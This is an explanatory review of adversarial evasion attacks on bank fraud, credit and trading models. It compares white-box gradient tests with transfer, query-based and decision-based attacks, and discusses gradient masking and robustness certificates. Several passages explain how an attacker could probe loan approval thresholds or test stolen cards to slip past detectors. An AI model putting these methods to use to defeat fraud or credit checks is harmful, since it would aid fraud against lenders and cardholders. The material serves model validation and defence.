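# Whether white-box robustness results carry over to black-box and grey-box attacks on deployed financial machine-learning models

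## Financial models, attackers and how robustness is measured

Banks, card issuers and lenders use machine-learning models to detect fraudulent payments, estimate which borrowers will repay, and trade. People who would gain from a wrong answer have a reason to alter the model's inputs. An evasion attack changes an input at decision time so that a trained model gives the answer the attacker wants. Model validation, the independent review that a financial institution carries out before and during a model's use, can include testing resistance to such attacks. In the usual test, the tester has complete knowledge of the model.

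Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a neural network. Its validation team picks 1,000 applications that the network correctly marked as too risky. The team uses the network's weights to compute which small changes to each application would lower its risk score fastest, then makes those changes. The network now approves 30 of the applications. The team accepts this 3% failure rate, and the model goes live. Some weeks later, a fraudster starts submitting applications. The fraudster has never seen the weights, does not know what kind of model the lender uses, and learns only whether each application is approved or declined.

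The lender may be able to treat the 3% as a ceiling for this person, since the fraudster knows less than the validation team did. But the network's gradients may have been a bad guide to its weak spots, a problem called gradient masking, in which case 3% is too low. The team may also have altered fields that no applicant controls, in which case 3% measures an attack that nobody can carry out.

### The models and what surrounds them

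*AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026), a speech by a member of the Executive Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), reports that nearly 90% of significant euro area banks already use AI. Significant banks are roughly the large ones that the ECB supervises directly. The 90% includes chatbots and marketing tools, so the figures for narrower uses are more relevant here. More than half of the banks use AI to detect fraud and cybercrime, and 30% use it for credit scoring.

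The best official evidence on which kinds of AI financial firms use is limited but consistent. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, summarised workshops that supervisors held with 13 banks and found that models built from decision trees were the main type for both credit scoring and fraud detection, while neural networks were used mostly for fraud detection. They warn against generalising from such a small sample.

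A decision tree puts a record through a chain of threshold tests, such as whether income is above 40,000 or whether there were more than two late payments, and outputs a number. A tree ensemble combines the numbers from many trees. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost is a popular program for this. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) gives gradient boosting as an example of the techniques banks use against fraud. Boosted trees are attractive because they are accurate on tables, the kind of data banks hold. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *FraudBench*, a benchmark of attacks on fraud and credit models, that deep networks still do not consistently beat boosted trees on such data.

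A tree's score changes only in jumps. In the tree above, raising the stated income from 38,000 to 39,000 leaves the score unchanged, but raising it past 40,000 makes the score jump. The derivative of the score is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps, so it gives a gradient attack no direction to follow. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat their gradient attack on XGBoost as a blank entry, not as evidence that XGBoost is robust. The standard gradient test cannot be run directly on what seems to be the most common type of model in the banks that Singh and colleagues describe.

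The model is also only one part of the system that an attacker faces. Input checks reject some records before they reach the model, such as those with a negative amount or an impossible card type, and people often review the model's output. The fraud models discussed in the ECB's workshops ran in real time and raised alerts that investigators followed up, while the credit models mostly advised a human decision-maker. The exception is small retail loans, which banks automate "sometimes" according to one ECB slide and "often" according to another. The fraudster in the opening example would most plausibly face a model acting alone when the target is one of these loans.

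*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) points out that fraud detectors usually work on aggregated features, which combine many past transactions to describe the customer's habits. A thief with a stolen card number can choose the amount, shop and time of a payment. But the detector may use the amount divided by the cardholder's monthly average, or the number of payments in the last day. The thief can change the history behind these features only by making more payments, and each one is another chance to get caught.

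None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning on its own after deployment. Banks have good reasons for this, such as easier auditing, but whatever an attacker learns about a model stays true until the bank retrains it. Lunghi and colleagues stress, however, that fraud systems have to keep adapting because customers' habits change. How long an attacker's knowledge stays useful depends on the retraining schedule, which outsiders rarely know.

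Attackers have a different kind of access to trading models. A model that forecasts short-term price moves takes in market data, which anyone can change slightly, at a cost, by placing orders. But an attacker cannot submit a finished record, because prices arrive one after another. Lunghi and colleagues explain that in data streams of this sort, an attacker has to commit to each change without seeing the rest of the series and cannot undo it. The attacker also doesn't receive the model's output and can only observe trades in the market, which may or may not come from the target.

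### Knowledge, access and capability

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A compact way to write this down comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, who treat knowledge as a list of four items:

κ = (D, X, f, w)

Here D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the trained weights. A white-box attacker has all four, and can therefore compute the model's gradients wherever they exist. A black-box attacker, in NIST's sense, has little or none of this information and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial information. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and one who knows the features and holds data distributed like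 the training data. NIST names finance among the fields where knowing the features matters, because a separate step in those fields turns raw data into features before training.

Hardly any loan applicant is a pure black-box attacker. The application form alone gives away part of X.

Papers also use these labels differently. The attacker that Demontis and colleagues call "black-box" knows the features and has a similar dataset but cannot query the target, which is a grey-box attacker under NIST's definitions. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, classifies attacks built on a stand-in model as black-box and access to the training data as grey-box, although the stand-in has to learn from some data. A success rate "against black-box attackers" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the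 four items the attacker had.

Access is a separate matter. It covers what the target returns and how often the attacker may query it. The target may return a score (such as a fraud probability of 0.83) or only a decision, and it may answer thousands of queries or only two. NIST lists query access as one of an attacker's capabilities, next to control over the input data, but it is useful to separate the two because a lender can restrict access without changing anything else, by withholding scores, limiting applications per person or answering a day later. Attempts also use up the attacker's resources. Lunghi and colleagues describe a fraudster who compromises a number of cards and runs trial payments to find out what the detector lets through, losing some of the cards when they are blocked.

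Capability, in the sense used from here on, means the changeable fields: the inputs that an attacker can really influence. In the threat model of Zeng and colleagues, a borrower can influence the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, but cannot edit credit-bureau records or the platform's internal risk features. An altered record must also be feasible, which means that it still obeys the rules that real data obey. The clearest such rule in lending is the instalment formula:

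instalment = L · r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

with loan amount L, monthly interest rate r and t months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,500 and leaves the instalment alone, the record contradicts itself (the instalment should be 315.54), and a simple check rejects it before the model gives any score.

The three properties vary independently. For example, a former employee may know the model's weights but be unable to change a credit bureau record, while a stranger with many stolen cards may have hundreds of attempts despite knowing nothing about the model.

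### Four ways to build an attack

**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** is the standard white-box attack and the usual content of a gradient test. The tester starts from a real record x with true label y and looks for a nearby record x′ on which the model's loss ℓ, its measure of error, is as large as possible. "Nearby" means within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the test allows, often written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: no single field may move by more than ε. Each step goes uphill on the loss and then, if it has left the permitted region, back to the closest permitted point. Demontis and colleagues write the step as

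x′ ← Π( x + η ∇ₓ ℓ(y, x, w) )

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, η the step size and Π the return to the permitted region. (The name says "descent" because one can equally describe the attack as going downhill on the loss for the answer the attacker wants.)

For example, suppose a lender computes a risk score of 2a − 3b + 0.2, where a is the amount requested and b is the stated income, both in standard deviations from the mean, and declines any application that scores above zero. An applicant with a = 0.1 and b = 0.05 scores 0.25 and is refused. The gradient of the score is (2, −3), so the attack lowers a and raises b. With a budget of 0.1, it changes each field by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.5 to −0.25, and the lender approves. With a budget of 0.04, the score drops only to 0.05, and the applicant is still refused. Because the model is linear, no other attack within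 the same budget could lower the score further, so the gradient test gives the worst case. In a neural network, the gradient changes from place to place, which is why the attack needs many steps and can get stuck.

The size of the budget is a choice, and an awkward one in finance. Zeng and colleagues use 0.1 after scaling the numeric fields to standard deviations. If incomes in a dataset had a standard deviation of 40,000, the attack could change an income by 4,000, which would be a modest misstatement. But no borrower could make the same 0.1 change to a field outside their control. The researchers describe the budget as a stress test, not a model of what an attack costs.

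**Transfer attacks** don't need the target's gradients. The attacker collects data similar to the target's, trains a substitute model on them, runs a gradient attack against the substitute, and submits the result to the real system. The formula above stays the same except that the substitute's weights replace w. The attacker may never query the target while preparing the attack; in other versions, which NIST also describes, the substitute is trained on the target's outputs. Demontis and colleagues use the record that the substitute misclassifies with the highest confidence the budget allows, rather than the first one it misclassifies. The two models' decision boundaries will not match exactly, and the extra margin makes the record more likely to be misclassified by the target too. The method also makes gradient attacks usable against tree ensembles, because the substitute can be a neural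 network even when the target is not.

The meaning of a reported transfer rate depends on its denominator. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the rate as the share of records that fool the target among those that fooled the substitute. If an attacker starts with 1,000 records, 600 fool the substitute, and 240 of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is 40% (240 of 600), but the attacker's yield is 24% (240 of 1,000).

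**Square Attack** is a query attack: it improves its input from the target's answers, and it needs those answers to be scores. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it on random search, which is about as simple as optimisation gets. Propose a random change, keep the result within the budget, submit it, and retain the change if the answer got better; otherwise discard it and propose another. "Better" means that the following margin shrank:

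L = (score of the correct class) − (highest score of any other class)

The attack succeeds once the margin L falls below zero. For a fraud detector with two classes and fraud probability p, the margin is 2p − 1. A fraudulent payment at p = 0.83 starts with a margin of 0.66. If a random change brings p down to 0.79, the margin falls to 0.58, and the attack keeps that change and continues from the altered payment. Each proposed change uses one query, and the published settings assume up to 10,000 queries. The attack uses no gradients, so it works on trees as readily as on networks.

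Square Attack is named after the square patches of pixels in which it makes random changes, a shape chosen because it suits the filters in image networks. The fields in a loan application have no spatial arrangement, and the order of the columns is arbitrary, so on tabular data the attack becomes a random search over groups of fields. The efficiency figures in the original paper are all for images and should not be expected to carry over.

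**HopSkipJump** makes do with decisions, which is what the fraudster in the opening example has. NIST describes it as a refinement of an earlier attack that wandered at random along the decision boundary. It starts from the far side, with a record that the target already approves (the fraudster could take somebody's genuine successful application) and works back towards the record that the attacker wants to pass. First it finds the boundary between the two by repeated halving: try the midpoint, keep whichever half still contains the switch from approved to declined, and repeat. Ten tries narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original length. At the boundary it sends out a batch of small random variations u₁ … u_B and notes for each whether the answer was approved (φ = +1) or declined (φ = −1). The average

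g ≈ (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b

points roughly into the approved region, and so serves as an estimate of a gradient that nobody computed. The attack takes a step along g, then halves its way back towards the original record, and ends up closer to it than before.

HopSkipJump shrinks the distance between the altered input and the original, whereas PGD and Square Attack work within a fixed budget, ε. Testers therefore count a HopSkipJump attack as successful if the final distance is within ε. With 100 variations per batch, one round takes about 110 queries. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST calls this a relatively small number, but it isn't small for someone who has to file a loan application for each query. Computing time can also be a constraint for testers who have the model on their own machine, and Zeng and colleagues ran HopSkipJump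 on only part of their benchmark for this reason.

### Attack success, robust accuracy and rare fraud

Two measures appear in nearly every paper. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose prediction the attack changes. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. A better attack can lower robust accuracy but never raise it, so any published figure is an upper limit on how robust the model is.

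Dyrmishi and colleagues note that attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to one only if the attacks start from inputs that the model classified correctly. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 records correctly and an attack flips 270 of them. The attack success rate is 30% of the 900, but robust accuracy over the whole set is 630 in 1,000, or 63%, not 70%. A success rate that pools both directions of error also includes some attacks that nobody would mount, because a fraudster wants fraud to pass as genuine, not the reverse.

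Accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud detector when fraud is rare. If 200 of 100,000 card payments (0.2%) are fraudulent, a detector that flags nothing is 99.8% accurate. Two other measures are recall, the share of frauds that the detector catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are fraud.

| | Frauds caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.80% | 0% | none |
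| Working detector | 150 | 300 | 99.65% | 75% | 33% |
| Same detector, every fraud evades it | 0 | 300 | 99.50% | 0% | 0% |

The useless model has higher accuracy than the working one. An attack that completely defeats the detector lowers its accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points, a drop that rounding could easily hide in a validation report.

Researchers therefore prefer measures of ranking, which do not depend on where the bank sets its alarm threshold. ROC AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the share of genuine payments wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose the working detector raises 3,000 false alarms instead of 300. The share of genuine payments flagged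 rises from 0.3% to 3%, which is a small move along the ROC curve. But precision falls from 33% to under 5%, and investigators must review 20 false alarms for every fraud they find. This change affects PR-AUC much more than ROC AUC. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues use PR-AUC as their main measure.

PR-AUC can also mislead because its baseline varies with the data. A random ranking scores about the share of positive cases, which is 0.002 for the payments above and 0.2 for a set of loans of which a fifth go bad. Before any attack, the neural network of Zeng and colleagues scores 0.683 on card fraud, about 400 times the baseline, and 0.308 on loan defaults, only about one and a half times the baseline, so the loan model had little performance to lose. PR-AUC also can't always fall to zero. When a fifth of the cases are positive, a ranking that is exactly backwards still scores a little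 over 0.1.

### Three public datasets

Much of the research relies on a few public datasets because banks do not publish their customers' records. The figures below for three such datasets are from Zeng and colleagues, whose benchmark includes all three.

| Dataset | Records | Positive cases | Input fields before processing | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | 63 | Loan default |
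| IEEE-CIS online transactions | 590,540 | 3.5% | 392 | Online payment fraud |
| European card data, 2013 | 284,807 | 0.17% | 30 | Card fraud |

The Lending Club data come from an American online lender and are the most useful of the three datasets for studying realistic attackers. The fields have plain meanings, so a reader can distinguish what the borrower states from what a credit bureau supplies. The fields should also satisfy rules that can be checked, such as the instalment formula and the requirement that open accounts not outnumber total accounts. The data's weakness is that they label defaults rather than attacks, so a borrower who loses a job and stops paying counts as a positive case.

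The IEEE-CIS data has some readable fields, such as the amount and card type, but many are opaque features internal to the payment platform. A tester has to guess which of them a fraudster could change, and the test result can depend on that guess.

The 2013 European card data are the hardest to interpret. To protect cardholders, the publishers replaced nearly all the original fields with principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the originals. Outsiders cannot tell whether a changed mixture corresponds to a possible payment, or whether a thief could produce it. The data also contain very few frauds. Zeng and colleagues use a tenth of the data and test on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten frauds in the test set, so each fraud caught or missed changes recall by about ten percentage points. Their clean score of 0.683 has a standard deviation of 0.189 over three runs, so a modest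 difference between two attacks or two defences on this dataset may be noise.

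## The case that white-box results hold against weaker attackers

The lender in the opening example hoped that no outsider could push its failure rate above 3%. The argument is that knowledge helps an attacker choose among the available changes but doesn't make new ones available. If every available change fails, the attacker fails no matter how much they know.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that white-box evaluation "implies robustness to black-box adversaries, but not the other way around".

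### The proof

Let S(x) be the set of records that an attacker may submit in place of record x, and let h(z) be the model's decision on record z. The model is robust at x if h(z) equals the true label y for every z in S(x). *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness the same way. An attacker is any procedure A that takes x and some knowledge κ and returns a record.

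1. A(x, κ) is in S(x), because the attacker can make only permitted changes.
2. h(z) = y for every z in S(x), because the model is robust at x.
3. Therefore h(A(x, κ)) = y, whatever A and κ are.

Repeated attempts don't help the attacker, since each attempt is also in S(x). The proof also covers an attacker who has fewer options than the tester. If a model is robust when every field can move by up to 0.1, a borrower who can move only three of those fields by up to 0.1 can't change the model's decision either.

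Let V be the share of correctly classified records in a dataset for which S(x) contains at least one record that the model misclassifies. No attacker can succeed on a larger share than V, and a perfect white-box attacker succeeds on exactly V.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method on this idea. They look for weights w that make the average worst-case loss small:

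ρ(w) = average over (x, y) of max ℓ(y, z, w), with z ranging over S(x)

If ρ is close to zero, no permitted attack can do much damage. With the usual two-class loss and a 50% threshold, each wrong decision has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so if the average worst-case loss is 0.05, attackers can fool the model on at most about 7% of records. Mądry and colleagues expected the guarantee to be even stronger against transfer attackers, and their image networks did resist those attackers better.

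### A linear credit score

Suppose a lender computes a default score (in log-odds) from the amount requested, stated income, stated debts and years at the current address, each measured in standard deviations. The weights are 2, −1.5, 1 and −0.5 respectively. The lender declines anyone who scores above 0, which corresponds to a 50% chance of default. One applicant scores 0.45, which corresponds to a chance of about 61%.

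| Attacker | Limit per field | Reduction in score | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the weights | 0.1 | 0.1 × (2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.5 | −0.05 | Approved |
| Has a substitute model with the wrong sign on the fourth weight | 0.1 | 0.1 × (2 + 1.5 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.4 | 0.05 | Declined |
| Has the same substitute model | 0.2 | 0.2 × (2 + 1.5 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.8 | −0.35 | Approved |

With the same limit, the transfer attacker does worse than the attacker who knows the weights, as the proof requires. The first two rows also show that a failed transfer attack doesn't establish white-box robustness, since the transfer attacker fails at this record even though the model is not robust there. With twice the limit, however, the transfer attacker achieves a larger reduction than the attacker who knows the weights.

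A second applicant scores 0.6. An attacker with full knowledge of the model and a limit of 0.1 can lower the score only to 0.1, so the lender has a proof that nobody can flip the decision within that limit. The transfer attacker, with a limit of 0.2, lowers the score to −0.2 and gets the loan. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only changes of up to 0.1.

### Proofs and attacks

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given record alters the decision. It holds against every attacker, including one who uses a method that nobody has invented yet. In the linear model, a certificate takes one line of arithmetic. For most other models, the exact worst case is hard to compute, so testers run an attack to search for a change that alters the decision.

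The lender measured P, the share of records on which PGD succeeds. Let B be the share on which some black-box attacker succeeds. The proof shows that P ≤ V and B ≤ V, but it does not show that B ≤ P, which the lender's reasoning requires.

Attacks set an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and proofs can set a lower one. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a network for handwritten digits whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 96.38%. Stronger attacks reduced this to 93.96%. The network also came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, so the true figure lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. Without the proof, we would not know how much further a better attack might reduce it.

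Supporters of white-box testing argue first that PGD seems to get close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that isolated worse points could still exist.

The other reply, which I think is better, is that a white-box attacker has the model and so can run query attacks on it as well as use its gradients. This is why Carlini and colleagues describe white-box attacks as a strict superset of black-box ones. If Square Attack succeeds where PGD fails, they would conclude that the white-box test was incomplete.

 

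Croce and Hein designed their test suite, AutoAttack, along these lines. It combines two improved versions of PGD, a third gradient attack and Square Attack, and counts the model as fooled on a record if any of the four succeeds. They ran it on 49 published image models with no random component. Robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

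### What certification can do for tabular models

Tree ensembles have no useful gradients, but they have a finite number of leaves, which makes robustness proofs possible in principle. However, verifying an ordinary tree ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large one. Exact solvers exist and can also be used as attacks, but they may run out of time.

Calzavara and colleagues avoid this by restricting training. If an attacker can change each field by up to 0.1, their method forbids two trees from splitting on the same field at thresholds within 0.2 of each other. A permitted change to a field can then cross thresholds in only one tree. The verifier can therefore compute the exact worst case by adding up the most damaging reachable leaf from each tree, in time proportional to the size of the ensemble. If the attacker instead has a total budget to divide among the fields,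 the problem becomes NP-hard again, although their algorithm for that case is fast in practice. They tested on images and web spam, so how much accuracy a credit model would lose from this restriction is an open question.

Ordinary XGBoost and LightGBM models have a faster but looser bound. *CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding up the lowest value an applicant can reach in each tree gives a floor under the total score. Adding up the highest values likewise gives a ceiling. If a refused applicant's ceiling is below the approval line, no change within the budget can win approval. The calculation takes milliseconds per person.

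The bound is loose because it treats the trees separately. Suppose one tree gives a higher score to loan terms above 40 months and another to terms below 32. An applicant who asks for 36 months and can change that by up to 6 could gain from either tree but not both, yet the bound counts both gains. A model that fails certification may therefore still be robust.

Hossain and colleagues instead want refused applicants to have recourse, meaning an affordable change that would reverse the decision. This goal points to a problem specific to lending. US lenders must tell refused applicants the specific reasons, and someone who then pays off a debt may submit exactly the same record as someone who lies about that debt. If no affordable change could reverse the model's decision, the liar would fail, but the honest applicant would also have no way to qualify. A lender can tell the two apart by checking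 documents, but not from a robustness certificate.

Financial records also mix numbers with categories, and separate certificates for each do not guarantee robustness when both change. Suppose a refused applicant has a default score of 0.5. Permitted changes to the numbers can lower it by 0.4, and changing the stated loan purpose can lower it by 0.3. Neither change alone is enough to reverse the refusal, but together they are, because they bring the score to −0.2. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a joint certificate for such cases.

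Their method extends randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a record and lets the model vote on them. For numeric fields, if a share p of the copies gets the right answer under noise of standard deviation σ, the certified distance is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. Smoothing works with any type of model, but the certificate applies to the vote, so the lender would have to deploy the vote too. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, note that it typically takes 100,000 model evaluations per record and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. They remove the sampling for ensembles of one-split trees and obtain exact certificates over numbers and categories together. The price is a simpler model, since a sum of one-split trees cannot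 represent interactions between fields.

Neural network verification is an active field, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 benchmarks. Scale can still be a problem, even on small financial datasets. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), which studies networks built from logic gates, reports that only one German Credit model, with 150 gates per layer, could be verified within an eight-hour limit, apart from some larger models at other settings.

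Certificates can safely omit rules such as the instalment formula. Dropping a rule enlarges S(x), so the proof covers some impossible records as well as all the possible ones. However, some records will fail certification only because of changes that nobody could submit.

A more basic limit, as Carlini and colleagues point out, is that a certificate covers specific records and not the next applicant's. A lender with a fast verifier could certify each application as it arrives. Suppose the verifier shows that changing each field of the submitted record by up to 0.1 would not change the decision. Then an applicant who altered each field by at most 0.1 gained nothing, because the honest record would have received the same decision.

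### Kerckhoffs's principle

The argument so far shows that a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands less informed ones, but not that a bank should require this much robustness. To justify that requirement, supporters cite a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, which became a foundation of cryptography. It holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about its design is public.

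Cryptographers do keep their keys secret. Carlini and colleagues accept secrets in machine learning only if the defender can easily replace them after a leak and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system.

A credit model's weights are hard to replace and hard to keep secret. Replacing them means retraining and revalidating the model, and a new model trained on the same data may share many of the old one's weaknesses. The model's outputs also reveal something about its weights, so an attacker can use those outputs to train a substitute. More directly, employees and contractors can copy the model, and thieves can steal it. A vendor may sell one model to many banks, in which case a leak at any of them exposes all the others, and a criminal might get access by posing as a customer.

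Some supporters don't require that the attacker know everything about the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, say that a convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. In card fraud, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, endorse the general principle but assume that attackers don't know the current weights, partly because the weights change over time.

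White-box testing is also practical, because a bank rarely knows what its attackers know and a white-box test doesn't require it to guess. It often takes less computation too. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient attacks on standard image tasks generally converge within 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

### Three conditions

The argument applies to a real test result only under three conditions. First, the attack must be strong enough for P to be close to V. A certificate settles this. Without one, Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that can expose a weak attack. For example, doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. Passing these checks makes a hidden weakness less likely but doesn't rule it out.

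The second condition is that the test permits every change the real attacker can make. A test that limits income changes to 0.1 standard deviations does not show whether the model withstands a borrower who doubles their stated income. Including changes the attacker cannot make is a safer mistake than leaving out ones they can, because a pass still covers the real attacker. But a failure is hard to interpret, since it may depend on a field the borrower cannot change.

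The third condition is that the bank deploys the same system that it tested. Retraining changes the weights, and even a new cut-off can void a certificate. With a cut-off of 0, the rejection of the applicant who scored 0.6 was safe, because an attack could lower the score to 0.1 at worst. If the bank relaxes the cut-off to 0.2, an applicant with a score of 0.1 is approved.

A white-box robustness result may not carry over even to a deployed model with identical weights, because computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that fooled a network which a verifier had declared robust, by exploiting rounding errors that the verifier had modelled inaccurately. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on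 the machine running them and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested. This second kind of failure requires someone to build the network dishonestly, so a bank that buys a model from a vendor would have to worry about it.

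## The case that a model can pass a white-box test and still be weak

The lender's 3% is an upper limit only if PGD found nearly every application that a permitted change could get approved. If the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, PGD fails even on applications that a small change would get approved. This is called gradient masking, and it lowers PGD's success rate even though the model is no harder to fool.

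### A tree with one split

Suppose a lender's model is a single decision tree with one test, which approves anyone with a stated income of at least 30,000. The model refuses an applicant who states an income of 29,900 but approves one who states 30,000.

The validation team lets PGD change the income by up to 4,000. The derivative of the score at 29,900 is zero, so the income stays at 29,900 however many steps PGD takes. The same happens for every other refused applicant, so the attack success rate is 0% and the model appears perfectly robust.

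An attacker who knows nothing about the tree tries 29,900, then 29,950, then 30,000, and has the loan after overstating the income by 100. Even blind guessing works. An income picked at random from the permitted range, 25,900 to 33,900, wins approval 49% of the time. (Some versions of PGD start from a random point, and those would find some of these cases, but by luck and not because of the gradient.)

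A gradient measures only how the model's output changes very close to a record, and here the output doesn't change until income has moved by 100. A boosted ensemble has many such thresholds, so Zeng and colleagues evaluate XGBoost with query attacks, which do lower its scores.

### How a network loses its gradients

Neural networks are smooth, but a preprocessing step can make the gradient zero almost everywhere, as it is for a tree. If the lender rounds incomes to the nearest thousand before passing them to the network, 41,200 and 41,300 both become 41,000, and the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere. The network's score may still depend strongly on income. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a simple remedy, which is to run the full system to get the score but leave out the rounding when computing the gradient. Since the rounded income is close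 to the original, the resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually good enough for an attack.

Engineers often store a network's numbers at low precision to save memory, and this rounding has a similar effect. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of models that run on small devices, reports that gradient attacks on such networks seem to fail, but that attacks built on a full-precision substitute often work better against them than against unrounded networks.

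Saturated outputs are harder to notice, because nobody has added anything to the model. A fraud network typically computes a raw score z and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). For a fraudulent payment, the usual loss is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to z is p − 1. At z = 20, p falls short of 1 by about two parts in a billion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1, which makes the derivative exactly 0, so PGD stops. Yet if raising one field by 0.1 would lower z by 21, the fraud probability would drop to 27% and the payment would go through. An attack on z instead of the loss would find this change. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients of this sort in networks that read voting ballots, and overcame them by changing the loss function.

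Some defences weaken the attack in another way, by altering each input at random before classifying it. The gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, but an attacker can correct for this by averaging the gradient over many draws. One defence, which resized and padded images at random, kept 32.8% accuracy under its developers' strongest attack. They dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". *Obfuscated Gradients* describes such an attack, which reduced the accuracy to zero.

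### From substitute models to broken defences

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked image classifiers using only the labels they returned. They collected a small set of images, had the target label them, and trained a substitute network on those labels. Then they shifted each image in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, had the target label the new images, and retrained the substitute. After several rounds, the substitute's decision boundaries roughly matched the target's, and an ordinary gradient attack on the substitute produced images that both models misclassified.

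They also tried this on defended networks. One was trained on images attacked with a budget of 0.15. When the attacker's budget was 0.3, an attack using the network's own gradient fooled it on 10% of images, while the attack through the substitute fooled it on 39%. The defence had reduced the gradients close to the training images, but the substitute's gradients were still useful because it hadn't been trained that way. With a training budget of 0.3, both attacks almost always failed, succeeding on only 0.9% and 1.3% of images. Adversarial training could therefore produce either masking or real resistance. However, the direct attack took only one gradient step, which is a weak test by later standards.

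Decision trees were the hardest of the target models to copy. A substitute network agreed with a tree on 63% of test images, compared with 78% to 82% for four other types of model.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains how training can create gradient masking by itself. Training against a single-step attack rewards a network for reducing its loss, whether it does so by becoming robust or by making its gradient so misleading that the attack produces harmless changes.

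The main example was an image network from an earlier project. Its developers expected it to resist black-box attackers because it withstood single-step attacks and because multi-step attacks rarely transferred between models. Without any attack, the network misclassified 22.0% of images. A single-step attack that used the network's own gradient raised this only to 26.6%, but the same attack built on a different, undefended network raised it to 36.3%. A second defended network also misclassified more images under a transferred attack (31.0%) than under the white-box one (21.4%).

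The first network's gradients were larger on average than an ordinary network's, but the loss curved so sharply around each image that the gradients pointed in a poor direction for an attack. Tramèr and colleagues then used half the budget on a random step to leave the sharply curved area, and took a single gradient step from there. The error rose to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random one reached only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better start than the network's gradient.

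To fix this, they trained new networks partly on attacks built on other, fixed models, whose gradients the training could not distort. One such network had a worst error of 33.4% under a set of transfer attacks, compared with 40.8% for the original. However, its error under the white-box single-step attack was 43.3%, compared with 26.6% for the original. Choosing between the two on the white-box result would therefore have favored the network that was weaker against transfer attacks.

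*Obfuscated Gradients* then showed how common the problem was. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The attacks failed to reduce the claimed robustness of the other two defences, one of which was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

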